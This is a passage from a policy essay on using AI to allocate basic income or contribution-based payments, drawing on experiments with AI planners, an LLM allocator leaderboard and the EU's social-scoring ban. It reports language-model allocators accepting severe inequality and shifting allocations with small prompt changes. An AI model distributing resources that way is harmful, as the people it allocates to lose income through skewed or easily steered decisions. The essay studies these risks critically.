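The third rule rewards poorer players for giving all they have, but the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins instead of the 10 they would have had by giving nothing. Richer players in the experiment often held back, which shrank the fund for everyone. The AI's rule also rewarded people according to the share of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

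The AI's rule also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, 61 former players who had about an hour's training and were paid £2 for each vote they won. It won 57.2% against a rule that a similar system had learned from perfectly self-interested simulated players. That rule gave most of the fund to the poorer majority, and the richer player stopped contributing.

When the richer player had 10 coins and the others had 2, however, the AI's rule won only 47.4% of votes against the third rule in the table, which was too close to call. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that starts from a random rule and improves it through rounds of human votes. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule also beat strong rules that people had designed.

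### When contributions refill the pool

A second game comes closer to the choice between a basic income and a contribution score. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a planner hands out resources from a shared pool to four players. Each player keeps as much as they like and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The game ends after 40 rounds, or earlier if the pool is empty. Forty groups played under each allocation rule.

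| How the planner divided the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games with all four players still active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2 | 2 |
| Half equally, half by contribution | 12 | 12 |
| By contribution only | 24 | 0 |
| Trained AI planner | 26 | 14 or 22 |

(The paper puts the last figure at 55% "of these", or about 14 of the 26 games, but 55% gives a whole number only if it means all 40.)

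Under equal shares, players kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. Under the contribution rule, anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and could never recover. The AI planner also stopped giving to players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, but then made a generous offer to bring them back. Players under the planner took home about 150% more than those under the contribution rule, with much less inequality.

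The researchers then wrote a simple formula that imitated the planner. It divided the pool almost entirely by contribution until the pool was nearly full, and then more equally. At 90% full it shared about a tenth equally, and at 97% about half. The formula performed about as well as the first AI planner and slightly worse than a retrained one, but players found it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because they had received a full explanation of the formula and only a vague one of the AI. Still, a government could use AI to discover a rule and then publish a simpler one that people can check.

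The collapse under equal shares is weaker evidence against basic income than it looks, because the pool in this game runs out unless recipients refill it. In a post-labor economy, machines would produce most of the income, so a person who gave nothing back would not deplete the fund in the same way. Contributions would still matter for things people want from each other, such as company in old age.

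The best rule also depends on the game. Koster and colleagues' planner was strictest when resources were scarce. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), which simulates players linked in networks, instead found that some protective redistribution helps when local resources are scarce. Governments that copied different results could therefore make opposite choices.

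### Language models as allocators

The planners in these games were specialized networks. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general-purpose language models as allocators. Each model distributed a long series of tasks among 12 recipients, which were smaller AI models of varying ability. Each task represented a chance to work. The score multiplied efficiency by equality, so a model could not do well by ignoring either.

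The best of the 20 models scored 30.1. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far scored 36.5, and one that favored the most efficient recipients scored 31.2. Assigning tasks at random scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the models did. Most models favored efficiency and accepted severe inequality. Some of the weaker ones also misjudged who was efficient, because they trusted a recipient's initial reputation over its results.

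Small changes in the instructions affected who got work. Limiting one model's explanation to a single sentence reduced its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with a penalty for inequality raised their scores by 0.08 on average. Newer models may allocate better, and the AI recipients had no living expenses, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would treat people. The sensitivity to instructions is more worrying, because whoever writes the instructions for a national system could change millions of incomes with one sentence.

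### What a game with perfect records leaves out

In both of Koster and colleagues' games, the computer recorded exactly what everyone had given. Players could not fake coins and did not dispute whether a coin was a contribution, so the main failures of real contribution scores could not occur.

The winning rule in the investment game also depended on what each person could have given. To apply it, a government would have to estimate each person's health, free time and abilities, and people would have a reason to understate them. Suppose the richer player in the earlier example could hide half of their 10 coins. Their gift of 5 would look like everything they had, and under the third rule they would get back 4.4 coins instead of 2.5. Honest people could also lose income, because illness and family duties are far easier to misjudge than a number of coins.

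The stakes were also small, since players in the investment game earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behavior will train a system may try to influence the rule it learns, and that there is no guarantee the rule will withstand these attempts. They add that a majority vote can override a minority's legitimate interests and leaves out deliberation. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to design policies, which elected officials would then decide whether to adopt.

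### What would carry over from existing systems

A score that decided someone's whole income would matter more to them than one that decided a subway discount or a place in a volunteer register. As with South Korea's school requirement, far more people would help, and more organizations would sign for hours that nobody had worked. False hours could be a bigger problem than they were in the schools, because refusing to sign might leave a neighbor unable to pay the rent.

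People would also find it harder to leave. A driver who loses an Uber account can try another app, and a programmer can ignore tea, but someone who depends on a national income would have to emigrate. Being able to leave also protects workers who stay, because a platform that treats workers badly may lose them. Drift is more dangerous when people can't leave. If Rongcheng's deductions for petitioning had reduced people's income, residents would have needed courage to complain about them.

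That danger would grow if one agency or company set the rules, ran the model and heard the appeals. A separate appeals body would help if it could see the evidence and overrule the model. Unlike the staff in Meritown, an AI system has no promotion at stake, but the agency running it may still want good totals.

Claimants can also use AI to forge evidence, even a thank-you letter from the person they claim to have visited. An identity check wouldn't catch this if the claimant is a real person. The obvious response is to demand evidence that is harder to fake, such as location records or cameras in the home, but then honest carers would be monitored too.

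The strongest argument for AI comes from the evidence on paperwork. Most of the existing enrollees who lost Medicaid under Nebraska's new rules had not supplied information. An AI system could search for missing records, telephone people in their own language, explain a decision and help them appeal the same day. It could do this for everyone, including people who can't afford a lawyer or spend an afternoon on hold. Some of the worst exclusion errors might then become rare.

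Using AI to measure contribution would weaken De Wispelaere and Stirton's objection without removing it. They distinguish the money a government spends on administration from what Adam Smith called the "trouble, vexation, and oppression" that officials impose on citizens. AI reduces the spending but may increase the burden on citizens, because an agency that could never afford to question every carer every day could then do so for almost nothing.

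Abundance could make errors cheaper to correct, but it also weakens the reason for checking. Let C be the harm from paying someone who doesn't qualify, L the harm from refusing someone who does, and p the probability that a claimant qualifies. Paying does less expected harm when

p > C / (C + L)

If wrongly paying someone and wrongly refusing someone are equally harmful, the agency should pay anyone who is more likely than not to qualify. If wrongly refusing someone is nine times as harmful, it should pay anyone with more than a 10% chance of qualifying. As a society gets richer, the harm of a wrong payment (C) falls because the money matters less, while a person without an income still can't eat. When C reaches zero, the agency should pay everyone without assessing their contribution. Someone who cares about reciprocity might coherently reply that paying a free rider is wrong however rich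 the country is, which keeps C above zero, but abundance is not a reason to hold that view.

### What the EU's ban on social scoring allows

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of a contribution score. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, explains that the draft law's definition covers evaluating people over time based on their social behavior or personal characteristics, when the resulting score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the original behavior or be unjustified or disproportionate to that behavior.

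The first draft of the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. The final ban also covers private companies but allows lawful evaluation for a legitimate purpose, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and its penalties six months later, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Evans and Nance, in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, put the maximum penalty at 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

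On a plain reading, the law would prohibit an AI system from cutting people's basic support because of their traffic offenses or complaints to officials, since these have nothing to do with their need for income. Refusing a community service stipend to someone who did no community service would be legal if it was justified and proportionate, because the penalty relates to the activity the stipend pays for. Taking away a person's entire income over one badly documented month would be hard to defend on that test. Courts would have to decide the cases in between, such as a bonus that is optional on paper but that people need to live on.

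The ban also applies only to AI, so a village official who adds up points on a calculator, as Yang Qiuyun did in Rongcheng, would probably fall outside it. Other laws on privacy or discrimination might still apply. Assessing whether someone can repay a loan is not banned in itself, but Kuo notes that the draft classed AI credit scoring as high-risk, which brings extra duties.

### A floor with rewards on top

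A government could pay everyone enough to live on and use a contribution score only to set a small supplement. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *There will be a growing sense that life is becoming more luck-driven* argues for an unconditional floor that is in place before people need it, so that losing a job no longer means a sudden fall into hardship.

The table compares two ways to pay up to $1,500 a month. In both, people earn the conditional part by recording 80 hours of activity, and one adult in five records no hours.

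| | Whole income depends on the score | $1,200 floor, up to $300 more |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly loss for someone wrongly scored at zero | $1,500 | $300 |
| Monthly gain from inventing all 80 hours | $1,500 | $300 |
| Reward for each real hour | $18.75 | $3.75 |
| Average cost per adult | $1,200 | $1,440 |

The floor costs 20% more here because it also supports people with no recorded hours. In return, a scoring mistake costs its victim a fifth as much, and cheating pays a fifth as much. People who lose income through illness can also regain it, whereas the contribution rule in Koster and colleagues' second game permanently excluded people after a single round. If the score works badly, a government can abolish it without leaving anyone destitute.

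The third row shows the floor's weakness. At $3.75 an hour, some people would stop helping, and the fall in teenage volunteering in South Korea suggests the loss could be large. A small payment might even put off people who would have helped for free. Supporters of a participation income could fairly say that the floor protects the people who receive money but does less for those who need a visitor.

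A town that needs someone to sit with dementia patients at night could instead hire people at a proper wage. The manager would have to check that they did the work, as any employer does, but the town would not need to score everybody else. A person who turned the job down would still have the $1,200.
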